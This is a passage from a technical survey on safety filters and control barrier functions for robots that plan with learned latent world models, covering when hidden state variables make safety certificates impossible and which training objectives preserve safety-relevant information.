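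Because the final bound is negative, it limits how unsafe the robot can become but does not guarantee safety. To guarantee it, the designer subtracts both margins from the barrier and enforces the result. For the cart with an exact model, this means keeping d − v²/4 at or above v², so d is at least 1.25v². This is the stopping distance of the weakest cart, so the filter treats every cart as if it had the weakest brake. The designer must also recheck the barrier condition at the shifted barrier's new boundary, because the robot may not be able to meet the stricter condition.

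### One hidden variable with numbers

Mootz and colleagues illustrate the bound with a system of two variables, of which the encoder keeps only the first, so z = x₁:

dx₁/dt = u

dx₂/dt = x₁ − a x₂

h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂

The number a is the rate at which the hidden variable x₂ decays by itself. The latent model dz/dt = u is exact, so γ = 0. The controller does nothing (u = 0), x₁ stays at 0.5, and x₂ starts somewhere between −0.5 and 0.8. The barrier φ = 1 − z therefore reads 0.5 the whole time. Meanwhile, x₂ drifts towards 0.5/a if a is positive. With x₂ = 0 as the reference, their formula for the defect gives the following values:

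| Decay rate a | Largest x₂ | Barrier | Fiber defect | Worst true safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 0 | unlimited | 0.5 | infinite | unlimited |

At a = 0.8, x₂ settles at 0.625, so the worst case is its largest starting value, 0.8. The true safety value can then be as low as 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. At a = 0.5, the worst-case safety value reaches zero, and with slower decay the system becomes unsafe. The barrier reading and the model error are the same in every row, so neither distinguishes a safe system from an unsafe one.

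Computing the defect exactly requires knowing which states the system can reach, but Mootz and colleagues also give a bound that needs less information. If differences in the hidden variables shrink at a rate of at least a, these variables start within a distance V₀ of zero, and the rest of the system pushes them at a speed of at most κ, then they stay within V₀ + κ/a of zero. The defect is at most twice this distance times the steepest slope of h along the fiber. In the example with a = 0.8, V₀ is 0.8 and κ is 0.5, so the distance is 1.425. The steepest slope is 0.5, so the bound is 2 × 1.425 × 0.5 = 1.425. The true defect is 0.4, and the bound is too loose to certify anything in this example.

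### When no certificate can exist

Mootz and colleagues define a *certificate* as a function φ of the latent state that never exceeds true safety at any reachable physical state. If a is negative in the example, x₂ grows instead of decaying, and no such function exists.

To see why, take a = −0.5 and start with x₁ = 0 and no control. In one run, x₂ starts at exactly 0 and stays there, so h = 1 forever. In another, it starts at 0.1 and grows as 0.1e^(0.5t), so

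h = 1 − 0.05e^(0.5t)

This falls below zero after about six time units and keeps falling without limit. The latent state is 0 throughout both runs, so a certificate would have the same fixed value φ(0) in both. That value would have to be no higher than h at every moment of the second run, which is impossible because h has no lower bound there.

The same pair of runs also rules out a reliable run-time monitor that reads only latent states and actions. These are identical throughout both runs, so the monitor gives the same output in each, however long its memory. It must either miss the failure or raise a false alarm in the safe run. Checking prediction errors does not help, because the latent model predicts both runs perfectly.

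The argument requires the hidden direction to be unobservable, unstable and unboundedly harmful. Without any one of these conditions, it no longer goes through:

- If x₂ influences x₁, it leaves a trace in the latent state, and a program with memory can in principle reconstruct it.
- If x₂ decays, it stays within a limited band, and the fiber defect is finite.
- If the harm has a limit, a cautious certificate exists even though x₂ is still invisible and growing. Mootz and colleagues replace x₂ in the safety function by tanh(x₂), which never exceeds 1. Then h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5 tanh(x₂) is always at least 0.5 − x₁, so φ = 0.5 − z is a certificate.

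A certificate can exist without being useful. If the weight on tanh(x₂) were 5 instead of 0.5, the certificate would be φ = −4 − z, which certifies safety only when z is −4 or lower. Most physical quantities are bounded, so the practical question is usually whether the defect leaves a certified region large enough for the robot to work in.

The wax in Kim and colleagues' experiment is probably such a case. Two pans that start at different temperatures approach the same temperature on the same hotplate, so the hidden difference decays and the defect is finite. But if the fiber still includes overheated wax, the filter cannot certify any pan that looks the same. Mutual information, which Kim and colleagues used to measure what an observation reveals, does not reflect whether a missing quantity grows or decays.

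### A test for linear systems

For linear systems, an engineer can check in advance whether a certificate is possible. Write the system as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu, z = Cx

and let h be a constant plus w · x, where the vector w gives the effect of each state variable on safety. The test has these steps:

1. Find all directions in which the state can change without ever affecting z, either now or later. These are the vectors d with Cd = 0, CAd = 0, CA²d = 0 and so on.
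2. Among these hidden directions, find the ones that grow by themselves.
3. Check that w · d = 0 for every hidden direction d that grows.

If the system passes the test, Mootz and colleagues call the safety function *safety-detectable*. The test does not depend on the controller, because two states that differ only in a hidden direction produce the same latent states and therefore receive the same actions. The difference between them therefore evolves by A alone.

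Ordinary *detectability* requires every hidden direction to decay, so that an estimator can eventually recover the whole state. Safety-detectability allows hidden directions to grow as long as safety does not depend on them. In the example with a = −0.5, x₂ is hidden and growing, so the system is not detectable. It is still safety-detectable with h = 1 − x₁, because x₂ has no effect on safety, but not with h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂, which depends on x₂.

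Control theorists already call this property *functional detectability*, where the goal is to estimate one function of the state rather than all of it. Fernando's *Unified Eigenvalue–Eigenspace Criteria for Functional Properties of Linear Systems* (2026) gives an equivalent test using matrix ranks. Its simplest form takes each eigenvalue λ of A whose mode does not decay, stacks the rows of λI − A on those of C, and checks whether adding the row w raises the rank. For a = −0.5, the growing mode has eigenvalue 0.5, and the stacked rows are (0.5, 0), (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which have rank 1. Adding w = (−1, −0.5) raises the rank to 2, so the test fails. Adding w = (−1, 0) leaves the rank at 1. If the goal is to estimate the entire state, the test becomes the classical one for detectability.

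*Nonlinear Functional Estimation* (Muntwiler, Köhler and Zeilinger, 2023) extends the idea to nonlinear systems with noise. It proves that a stable estimator for a quantity exists if and only if, roughly, the quantity converges to the same value in any two trajectories that have the same noise and the same measurements. In its example of a power network, the total load can be estimated although the full state cannot.

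For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues prove that if h is safety-detectable, the defect is finite and every calibrated barrier transfers to the physical system with a finite margin. If it isn't, no continuous certificate exists. They prove the second result by comparing a trajectory with two others, shifted slightly from it in opposite directions along a hidden direction that affects safety and along which differences grow. All three have the same latent states, but at any moment one of the shifted trajectories is less safe than the original, by an amount that grows without limit.

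The result requires that the visible part of the state and the set of starting states be bounded, and that no hidden direction lie exactly between growth and decay. The impossibility half also assumes a trajectory on which h does not rise forever. Without that assumption, a controller could avoid the impossibility result by driving the hidden variable further and further in the harmless direction.

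### A cartpole encoder that drops the cart

Mootz and colleagues show that the impossible case can arise in a familiar machine, the cartpole. The cart fails if it runs off its track, which extends 2 m to either side of the centre. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity.

This is enough to balance the pole. Without friction, a pole on a cart that rolls at constant speed behaves like one on a cart at rest, so the pole's motion depends only on its own angle, its angular velocity and the force on the cart. Leaving the cart's position and velocity out of the latent state therefore doesn't make predictions of the pole's motion less accurate.

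Mootz and colleagues ran the simulation twice with the pole tilted by 0.1 radians. In one run, the cart started at rest in the centre and left the track after 9.0 seconds. In the other, it started 1.5 m from the centre at 0.5 m/s and left at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. The latent states and the model's errors were identical in both runs, so no program that read only the latent states and actions could have predicted which end the cart would reach or when.

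The linear test does not cover this example, because a rolling cart neither speeds up nor slows down by itself. If the pole is upright and the cart is already rolling, the latent state stays at zero while the cart keeps moving away, so h has no lower bound on the fiber over zero.

A training objective that rewards only accurate predictions of the latent state does not favor a better encoder over this one, even though nobody would choose this encoder for a cart on a short track and a camera image would normally show the cart. Mootz and colleagues also estimated both margins for 60 trained cartpole encoders, which a later section covers.

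### When memory helps

If the hidden variable has no effect on the latent state, remembering past latent states does not help. The situation changes if x₂ leaks into the latent state with a gain c:

dz/dt = u + c x₂

A program that measures how fast z changes can then solve for the hidden variable:

x₂ = (dz/dt − u)/c

Dividing by c also divides the measurement error by c. Suppose the program estimates dz/dt to within 0.01. Its error in x₂ is then at most 0.01 when c = 1, but can reach 1 when c = 0.01. Since h contains 0.5x₂, an error of 1 in x₂ may put the safety estimate off by 0.5. When x₁ is near zero, the robot becomes unsafe at x₂ = 2, where the leak changes dz/dt by only 0.02 if c = 0.01. The effect of a growing hidden variable may therefore exceed the measurement error only shortly before the failure.

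A latent model that ignores the hidden variable x₂ is wrong by c x₂, so the model looks accurate when the leak is weak. A weak leak also makes x₂ hard to recover. Averaging over a longer period reduces the noise, but x₂ keeps growing in the meantime. Mootz and colleagues leave open how the noise and the required observation time change as the leak becomes weaker.

For a cart's brake strength, c is zero until the robot taps the brake. In a linear system, choosing different actions wouldn't help, because two states that can't be distinguished under one sequence of actions can't be distinguished under any other. The cart isn't linear in this sense, since its brake strength multiplies the brake command. Mootz and colleagues call two states indistinguishable if they produce the same latent states under the robot's own policy, so two carts with different brake strengths can be indistinguishable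 just because the policy never taps the brake.

### Barriers for uncertain state estimates

An older approach keeps the physical state variables and allows for errors in their estimated values. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, assume that a perception system estimates the state x̂ from a measurement with an error of at most ε. Their filter requires

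(predicted rate of change of h at x̂) − ε(k₁ + k₂‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

where α is now an increasing function instead of a single rate. The constants k₁ and k₂ describe how quickly the terms of the barrier condition can change from one state to a nearby one. The extra term grows with the size of the action u, because a wrong state estimate also means a wrong estimate of what the action will do. If the condition holds at the estimated state, the ordinary barrier condition holds at the true one.

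In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) tested the method on a real Segway that estimated its position with a camera. The Segway had to stay within 2 m of its starting point while the driver commanded 1 m/s forwards. They set ε at 0.4 m after comparing the estimates with more accurate sensors. With an ordinary barrier filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit, but the real Segway crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter, both the estimated and real positions stayed within the limit.

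Dean and colleagues assume that each measurement uniquely determines the state, so the only problem is estimation error. This assumption excludes variables such as brake strength, although a designer who thought of brake strength could use its known range as an error bound.

A large error bound can also leave the filter without any acceptable action. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) gives the example of a system with dx/dt = x + u that must stay between −1 and 1, with barrier h = 1 − x². At x = 1, the barrier condition requires u ≤ −1, and at x = −1 it requires u ≥ 1. If the estimate is 0 but could be off by as much as 1, no action is safe for every possible state.

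They prove that this cannot happen if pushing in one direction raises the barrier in every safe state and there is no limit on how hard the system can push. Lifting the pan of wax is such a direction, but a gripper holding a crisp has none.

For systems where the right direction varies, Nanayakkara and colleagues add barriers that confine the system to a region where that direction stays the same. In one of their simulations, a filter without these barriers repeatedly reached states where no action was acceptable. However, the added barriers prevent the system from using the whole safe set. An earlier method by the same researchers, in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025), does not require the designer to know the size of the error in advance.

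### Checking a whole set of states

In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) bring error bounds into the latent state. They represent the uncertainty about the physical state as a zonotope, a symmetric shape with flat faces, and pass it through the encoder layer by layer. At each layer, they make the shape large enough to contain every possible output. The filter then uses the lowest barrier value in the resulting set instead of the value at its centre.

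In a simulated test, a quadrotor had to carry a load on a rod through a gate. The encoder compressed 16 state variables into 8 numbers, and three barriers covered vertical clearance, sideways clearance and the load's swing. The quadrotor passed through the gate in all five test scenarios with the set-based filter, in one with a filter that checked only the centre, and in two with a filter that subtracted a fixed margin of 0.031 from every barrier.

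The fixed margin was the average gap between the centre value and the lowest value. This was too small for vertical clearance, where the gap averaged 0.070, and more than enough for the swing barrier, where it averaged 0.006. A separate fixed margin for each barrier would have been a fairer comparison, but Wu and colleagues did not test one. They also tested only five scenarios, and the filter that checked only the centre failed in the easiest one but passed the next.

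The paper acknowledges that its formal guarantee does not hold for the trained model. The largest latent-model error in 547 validation steps near the gate was 2.46. Multiplied by the slopes of the barriers, this error exceeds the filter's allowance for model error by 0.67 to 2.33. The set-based check corrects gaps of at most about 0.09, so model error is a much bigger obstacle to a proof than state uncertainty.

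A set of this kind also differs from a fiber, which depends on the encoder and doesn't shrink when better sensors reduce the uncertainty about the physical state. Wu and colleagues guarantee only that the barrier is positive for every state in the set. The barrier has the same value for any two states that share a latent state, even if their clearances differ.

### Bounding the risk without recovering the variable

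A robot may not need to identify a hidden variable if it only has to keep the probability of failure low. Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, use the probability that the system will stay safe until the end of an episode if it follows a fixed reference policy from now on. This probability depends only on the observed state and the remaining time, because it averages over the hidden variable. Their safety filter allows an action only if the expected probability after the action is at least as high as the current one.

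If the probability starts above 1 − ε, its expected value stays above 1 − ε at every later step. The filter always has an action it can allow, because the current probability is an average over the reference policy's actions, and the best available action gives a probability at least as high as that average.

Estimates of the probability from recordings can be biased if whoever chose the actions knew something the recordings leave out. Suppose drivers can see how slippery a road is and brake harder on ice, but the recordings do not include slipperiness. Hard braking then looks less effective than it is, and gentle braking more effective, because most of the hard braking happened on ice. The same bias could affect a world model trained on remote-control recordings if the operator knew something that the robot's sensors missed. Jing and Nakahira correct this bias with methods from causal inference,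 one of which uses another recorded variable through which the action has its entire effect.

They simulated a car that had to obey a changing speed limit on roads of varying slipperiness, with ε = 0.2 and ten steps per episode. Their filter met the target, but a barrier filter based on the uncorrected recordings did not. Their filter received an unbiased estimate of the probabilities, so the test left out the difficulty of learning them.

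Their proof requires the hidden variable's current value, given the observed state, to be independent of everything that happened before, as if the road's slipperiness were drawn afresh at each step. A cart's brake strength violates this because it stays the same from one stop to the next. If one cart in twenty has a brake that always fails in an emergency stop, 95% of carts survive ten such stops. If brake strength were redrawn at every stop, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) would survive. The method also requires the observed state to show whether the system is safe now, so it can address a prediction gap but not an estimation gap.

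### What image-based recurrent models do not satisfy

The transfer bound of Mootz and colleagues assumes that the latent state is a smooth function of the current physical state. In a Dreamer model, the latent state also depends on past images and actions, so the same physical state can have many latent states. Dreamer's latent state also contains discrete variables, which jump instead of changing smoothly, so treating the robot and the model's memory as a single larger system would not be enough to satisfy the assumption. Mootz and colleagues leave recurrent and discrete encoders to future work, and Lutkus and colleagues do the same for control from camera images.

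The impossibility argument is easier to apply to the physical robot. If two physical histories produce the same images, sensor readings and actions, every encoder, with or without memory, receives the same input in both, so a larger model or more training data cannot separate them.

The proofs also assume that the latent-model error is a true maximum over all states the robot can reach. Tests on recorded data show only the largest error in the sample. Wu and colleagues set their filter's allowance to cover 99.5% of the errors they observed, and acknowledge that this is not a worst-case bound. Lutkus and colleagues checked their cartpole, which has only four state variables, on a grid of points, but no comparable grid exists for camera images. They note that even the grid check is not a rigorous verification.

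The barrier condition must also hold at every relevant latent state. Reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts does not guarantee this.

Computing the fiber defect requires the true safety function and the physical states on each fiber. Mootz and colleagues could estimate the defect for the cartpole because their simulation provided the exact state, and their encoders took that state as input instead of images. For the bag of sweets, a researcher would need to know which arrangements of the sweets are possible for each latent state and how close each arrangement is to a spill, and nobody has a formula for that closeness.

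## What world-model training keeps and what it discards

Mootz and colleagues designed by hand the cartpole encoder that leaves out the cart. Toso and colleagues address whether ordinary JEPA training can produce such an encoder.

### A perfect predictor without the growing mode

The motion of a linear system splits into modes, directions in which a deviation is multiplied by a fixed factor at every step. If the factor's magnitude is below 1, the deviation dies out. If it is above 1, the mode is unstable and the deviation grows until an action corrects it, as when a pole starts to tip.

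Toso and colleagues prove that a controller that reads only the latent state can stabilise a linear system if and only if the latent state is detectable, meaning that every mode that doesn't decay on its own affects it. If a growing mode doesn't affect the latent state, the controller can't distinguish two states that differ only along that mode, as in the impossibility argument of Mootz and colleagues. An estimator can recover what the controller needs from a detectable latent state. The proof assumes that a controller that knew the full state could stabilise the system.

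They then prove that training can reach its minimum while the encoder discards all the unstable modes. A system with two modes shows how:

u′ = 1.2u + a

s′ = 0.5s + a

Suppose the encoder keeps only s and divides it by its standard deviation σ, so z = s/σ. The predictor z′ = 0.5z + a/σ is then exact, so the prediction loss is zero. LeWorldModel's second loss term, SIGReg, pushes latent vectors towards a Gaussian distribution. If s is Gaussian in the training data, z already has the required distribution, so this loss is also at its minimum.

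Meanwhile, u grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. Without any action, a deviation of 0.01 grows to 0.38 after 20 steps and 14.7 after 40. Over the same period z shrinks towards zero, so a controller that reads z has nothing to correct.

An encoder that kept only u would also allow perfect prediction, so the prediction loss does not favour either mode. The training data may determine which one the encoder keeps. In a similar system with factors of 1.25 and 0.85, Toso and colleagues drew starting deviations typically 30 times smaller along the growing mode than along the shrinking one. They argue that this is realistic, because a robot that avoids falling over rarely records large deviations in the unstable direction. A model with a one-number latent state, trained with prediction and SIGReg, learned a badly misaligned growing direction, and the controller based on it failed. The same happened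 with a linearised cartpole when the encoder compressed its four state variables into three numbers.

The proof shows only that such a minimum exists for some systems and data, and it assumes a latent state with fewer dimensions than the physical state. A latent state of 192 numbers is large enough to encode every variable of a cartpole, so the question there is whether the model learns to encode them all.

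### Reconstructing the actions

Toso and colleagues' remedy is a further network D that receives the first and last latent states of a window of H steps and has to reconstruct the actions in between. Its loss is

mean of (1/H) Σₖ ‖ D(z₀, z_H)ₖ − aₖ ‖²

where the sum runs over the H actions. In the basic version this loss replaces SIGReg, since a collapsed encoder would make the actions impossible to reconstruct. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) had already used a one-step version to prevent collapse.

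In the example with two modes, two steps lead to

u₂ = 1.44u₀ + 1.2a₀ + a₁

s₂ = 0.25s₀ + 0.5a₀ + a₁

The action sequences (2, 0) and (0, 1) both add 1 to s₂, so a network given only s₀ and s₂ cannot tell which sequence was taken. They add 2.4 and 1 to u₂, respectively, so the actions can be recovered if the encoder keeps both s and u. A single step would not force the encoder to keep u, because a₀ = s₁ − 0.5s₀ gives the action exactly from s alone.

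The general theorem states that if reconstruction is exact, the encoder keeps every direction in which the actions can move the state within H steps. As in the example, if some sequence of actions moved the state without changing the last latent state, adding it to the recorded actions would leave the latent states at both ends of the window unchanged. D would then have to produce two different outputs from the same input.

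The theorem covers linear systems and requires recorded actions that vary freely from every starting state, which rules out data from a deterministic policy. Exact reconstruction also requires that the number of action values in the window not exceed the dimension of either the physical state or the latent state. With two state variables and one action per step, exact reconstruction is impossible for windows longer than two steps. Toso and colleagues therefore use the loss to influence the encoder without expecting the loss to reach zero.

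A second theorem shows that as the window length H grows, the directions most affected by the actions converge to the unstable modes, because early actions have a growing effect on these modes and a fading effect on the others. In the two-mode example, the most affected direction is 25° away from the growing mode over three steps and less than 2° away over ten. But a ten-step window is too long for exact reconstruction in this system, so the two theorems don't fully support each other. The experiments with images use three-step windows.

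### Balancing, walking and navigating

Toso and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. The most direct test was balancing a cartpole with a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard feedback rule that they computed from the learned predictor's behaviour near the upright position. They also tried a planner that samples many action sequences and one that improves a sequence by following gradients. Both replan repeatedly. Each entry gives the success rate over ten trials of 300 steps:

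| Training | LQR | Sampling planner | Gradient planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step prediction, SIGReg | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Multi-step prediction, SIGReg | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| One-step prediction, action reconstruction | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-step prediction, SIGReg, action reconstruction | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Toso and colleagues take the LQR column as confirmation that standard training can discard unstable directions, but the other columns suggest a milder problem. A planner that keeps a pole upright for 300 steps must be getting information about the pole's motion from the latent state, so the models trained with SIGReg probably retained it. However, their predictors were not accurate enough near the upright position to yield a working feedback rule. Toso and colleagues also note that these models retain enough information for replanning.

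The encoder received all four physical variables of the cartpole alongside the images, so the experiment doesn't show what it would have extracted from images alone. When these variables were removed from models with a frozen image encoder called iBOT, every controller failed in every trial.

The walking results are stronger evidence for the method, because a sampling planner did not compensate for standard training in this task. The planner started its search from the actions of a policy that could already walk. It moved a two-legged robot forward by an average of 14.43 m when planning with the true simulator, 9.15 m with the model trained on action reconstruction, and 0.06 m and 0.66 m with the two SIGReg models.

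In a maze task without unstable modes, the choice between SIGReg and action reconstruction mattered little, as the theory predicts. The sampling planner succeeded in 90% of trials with SIGReg and 90% to 100% with the various forms of action reconstruction. All these comparisons used only ten trials each, and the paper lists a single random seed for training.

### What the actions cannot influence

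Training a model to reconstruct actions can preserve only information connected with those actions. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested a feature that has no such connection. Each observation is a 12-by-12-pixel image with a predictably moving background and a 3-by-3 patch in one corner. At each step, the patch takes one of two values at random, whatever the agent does, and that value determines which action earns a reward. The patch is like a warning lamp that a robot can neither control nor predict.

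Pendharkar trained the same encoder with six objectives, using random actions, then measured how accurately a linear classifier could read the patch from the latent state. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Training objective | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Reconstruct the image | 1.00 |
| Predict the next latent state | 0.51 |
| Predict it from the latent state and the action | 0.52 |
| Predict it and favour controllable features | 0.52 |
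| Reconstruct the action | 0.52 |
| Predict the next latent state and the reward | 1.00 |

With plain latent prediction, increasing the latent state from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56. The environments are tiny and artificial, so the study shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

The result for action reconstruction depends on how the recorded actions were chosen. When Pendharkar used actions correlated with the patch, the same objective could retain the patch. Recordings of an operator who reacts to a warning lamp may therefore lead an encoder to represent the lamp, while recordings of random motion would not. Consistent with this, *Hamiltonian JEPA* (2026) cites earlier theory that, under certain assumptions, predicting actions over several steps identifies the part of the state that the agent controls.

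Pendharkar's patch was unpredictable, but it also predicted nothing else in the image. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, show that this second property matters. They prove that an ideally trained JEPA keeps the set of features whose present values carry the most information about that same set's next values, among the sets that fit the latent state. In symbols, it maximises

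I( Yₜ(S); Yₜ₊₁(S) )

where Yₜ(S) stands for the values of the features in set S at time t. An unpredictable feature can belong to the best set if it helps predict the others.

In one experiment, a randomly changing traffic light appeared next to two pictures, one of which was replaced at each step. The more strongly the light determined which picture would be replaced, the more accurately a probe could read the light from the latent state. This suggests that a JEPA is more likely to represent a warning lamp if its training recordings also show what follows when the lamp lights up.

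The theory also explains a bias towards things that change slowly, since their next values are easy to predict. Levy and colleagues describe an earlier JEPA, trained on the video game Pong, that encoded the score and suppressed the ball. A safety filter would need the opposite bias, because fast objects leave the least time to react.

Features also compete for space in the latent state. When Levy and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing one picture, the latent state represented a related picture better and unrelated ones worse. A designer who adds a training target for one safety-relevant quantity should therefore check that another has not become harder to read from the latent state. The latent state in these experiments had only three dimensions, so the competition was much stronger than in a typical world model.

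### What other objectives favour

**Image reconstruction** kept the patch in Pendharkar's test, but it kept irrelevant features just as well. The patch covered a sixteenth of the image. A lamp with the same number of pixels would cover about 0.02% of a 224 by 224 image, so getting it wrong would add almost nothing to the decoder's reconstruction loss. Reconstruction therefore tends to preserve features that cover many pixels.

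**Prediction targets** beyond the next latent state can make a large difference to what the latent state keeps. Tan and colleagues compared models of their simulated pushing task that predicted only the next step with models that also predicted 4 and 16 steps ahead. In one setting, the share of the variation in an object's velocity that a linear probe could explain rose from 30% to 64% with the longer predictions. They explain that velocity hardly changes the next frame but greatly changes the frame 16 steps later.

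Their real-robot data show that training can remove information an encoder initially preserves. With a randomly initialised encoder that received force readings, a probe explained 91% of the variation in the current force. After training to predict only visual latent states, the probe did worse than always guessing the average force. When force was also a prediction target, the probe explained 88%.

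**Frozen features** reflect what was useful for the encoder's original training task, which may or may not suit the robot. Toso and colleagues added a small trainable network to each of two frozen encoders. With iBOT, training on multi-step prediction and action reconstruction produced an LQR controller that balanced the cartpole in all ten trials. None of the combinations they tried with DINOv2 produced a working controller. Small movements near the upright position changed DINOv2's summary vector 22 to 26 times as much as they changed the physical state, while iBOT's changed about as much as the state. This difference may have made the motion harder to model with DINOv2, though the raw ratios depend partly on how each encoder scales its output.

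Frozen features can also be an advantage. In a simulated task with a robot arm and a cube, Maes and colleagues found that the arm's joint velocity and the gripper's rotation were easier to read from DINO-WM's frozen features than from LeWorldModel's latent state. They attribute this to the much larger set of images used to train the frozen encoder.

**Reward prediction** retained the features that determined the reward in Pendharkar's test and left out those that did not. It also needed few labels. With rewards for only 2% of the recorded steps, the classifier's accuracy on the patch was 77%. The drawback for safety is that predicting a reward for pouring quickly does not require representing the liquid's temperature, unless burns reduce the reward.

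Training for **invariance to distractors** removes information on purpose. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on top of frozen features so that situations that evolve similarly have similar latent states. In a simulated maze, DINO-WM reached the goal in 80% of 50 trials with the original background, but its success rate fell by an average of 21.5% when the background changed or coloured dots moved across the image. The new method's success rate was 78% with the original background and did not fall on average under the same changes. On the block-pushing task Push-T, with little training data, the new method succeeded less often than DINO-WM under the original conditions (36% compared with 48%) but more often under the changed ones (an average of about 33% compared with 25%).

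The standard similarity measure behind this method, the bisimulation metric, also separates situations that earn different rewards. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues drop the reward term so that training needs no rewards. This is convenient for navigation but could be dangerous for a safety filter. Suppose coloured tape on the floor marks an area the robot must not enter. The robot moves the same way on both sides of the tape, so by this measure the colour is a distraction, even though it defines the failure set.

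### Readable is not the same as used

Most of these studies rely on probes. A successful probe shows that the latent state contains the information. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) points out that the world model may not use it, and recommends changing the latent state and checking whether the predicted future changes accordingly. The distinction matters for a safety filter because a failure classifier reads the latent state directly, whereas a value function or shield depends on how the predictor uses that state.

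Tan and colleagues measured both how well a probe could read physical quantities from a model's latent state and how well the model's forecasts reflected them. Adding training targets that made an object's mass easier to read raised the share of its variation that a probe could explain from 10% to 48%. But the model's predictions of how far a push would move the object varied with mass at only 23% of the true rate, and the overall error in the predicted effect rose slightly. A probe could read the drag on a gliding object almost perfectly from the same model's latent state, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further. Their ordinary model forecast the effect of drag correctly, even though the probe read drag poorly from its latent state.

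Tan and colleagues reduced the error in the predicted effect of a push from 0.34 to 0.19 by training new prediction networks on the difference an action makes instead of on future latent states. The encoder and the latent state were the same in both cases.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found a similar gap in the existing models DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2, the last of which learns from rewards without reconstructing images. They used simple simulated tasks whose physical state they knew. Their main measure compares the latent state a model predicts several steps ahead with the one it later encodes from the real observation. A score of 100% means perfect agreement.

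Positions were generally easy to read from the latent states, but velocities were harder, especially in models trained on images. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore gave the image-based models the true velocities in a task where a cartpole has to swing its pole up. TD-MPC2's score ten steps ahead rose from 30% to 81%. DreamerV3's fell from 64% to 38%, perhaps because its predictor didn't receive the velocities that its encoder did. LeWorldModel's rose from 97% to nearly 100%. However, its reward only increased from 151 to 178, far below the 757 it achieved with the full physical state as input, so missing velocity was only part of the problem.

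In a further test, LeWorldModel received the complete physical state in scrambled form. The scrambling was reversible, so no information was lost, but the model failed the task after two layers of scrambling.

A model can also perform well without good predictions. TD-MPC2 earned high rewards from image inputs even where its predicted latent states were poor, because its reward, value and policy networks compensated. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed those networks and planned with the predictor alone, performance dropped sharply on two of the three tasks. A robot's success at its task is therefore weak evidence that the same model's forecasts are accurate enough for a safety filter. Maes and colleagues report that, in a simple navigation task, LeWorldModel's latent state encoded the agent's position at least as well as a competing model's did, but planning with LeWorldModel worked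 less well.

*UWM-JEPA* (Radha and Goktas, 2026) tries to separate the encoder's role from the predictor's in a simulated system with a hidden velocity. Its latent state is a density matrix, a tool from quantum physics that can represent several weighted possibilities at once. The predictor can move these possibilities around but cannot blur them together. A probe could read the velocity about equally well from this model and from an ordinary recurrent model with the same number of trainable parameters, explaining 90% and 89% of its variation.

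The models differed once they had to predict without new observations. The new model correctly predicted the direction of the hidden velocity five steps ahead 77% of the time. The recurrent model was correct 53% of the time, the same as always predicting the more common direction. A recurrent network trained directly on this task reached 96%, so the observations and actions contained the necessary information.

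Radha and Goktas conclude that the predictor accounts for the difference. The clearest support comes from a larger recurrent model. A probe could read the direction with 87% accuracy from the encoder's output when the encoder had received the later observations, but with only 48% accuracy from the latent state that the predictor had rolled forward. In the three other sizes they tested, probe accuracy on the encoder's output was only 57% to 65%, so the encoder was at least part of the problem in those models.

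They also found that a predictor can learn to ignore the robot's actions. With ordinary training, the part of their predictor that depends on the action shrank to about 3% of the size of the part that does not. A filter using such a predictor would get nearly the same forecast for braking as for driving on. Training on the simulated outcomes of alternative actions made the two parts the same size, but this requires a simulator that can restart from any recorded state. Even then, the model scored 73% on the velocity question without any actions, only four points less than with the correct ones.

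*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes a remedy that needs only recorded data. One network is trained to reconstruct the action both from pairs of encoded latent states and from pairs that include a predicted state. The predictor then has to represent an action's effect in the same form as the encoder does.

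## Simulated comparisons of encoders trained with and without safety labels

The objectives in the previous section keep or lose safety-relevant quantities largely as a side effect. A designer who knows which quantity matters, or can label unsafe outcomes, can use that quantity or those labels as a training target. Two simulation studies compare encoders trained with and without such a target. On a cartpole, the target made a large difference. In a maze, adding safety labels to the world model's training had almost no effect, but a separate encoder trained on the same labels did much better.

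### Sixty cartpole encoders

After hand-designing an encoder that discards the cart's state, Mootz and colleagues trained 60 encoders, each of which compresses the cartpole's four state variables into two numbers. The track again extends 2 m to either side of the centre. True safety is h = 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position, so it falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at either end.

The training data were 40 eight-second runs in which an expert controller with access to the full state balanced the pole. Every encoder was trained to produce a latent state whose motion a linear model could predict and from which a linear rule could reproduce the expert's actions. For half of the encoders, the training loss also included a *safety-readout loss*, which is ten times the mean squared error of a linear rule that computes the cart's position from the latent state. The two encoders in each of the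 30 pairs had the same random seed and differed only in whether their training included this loss.

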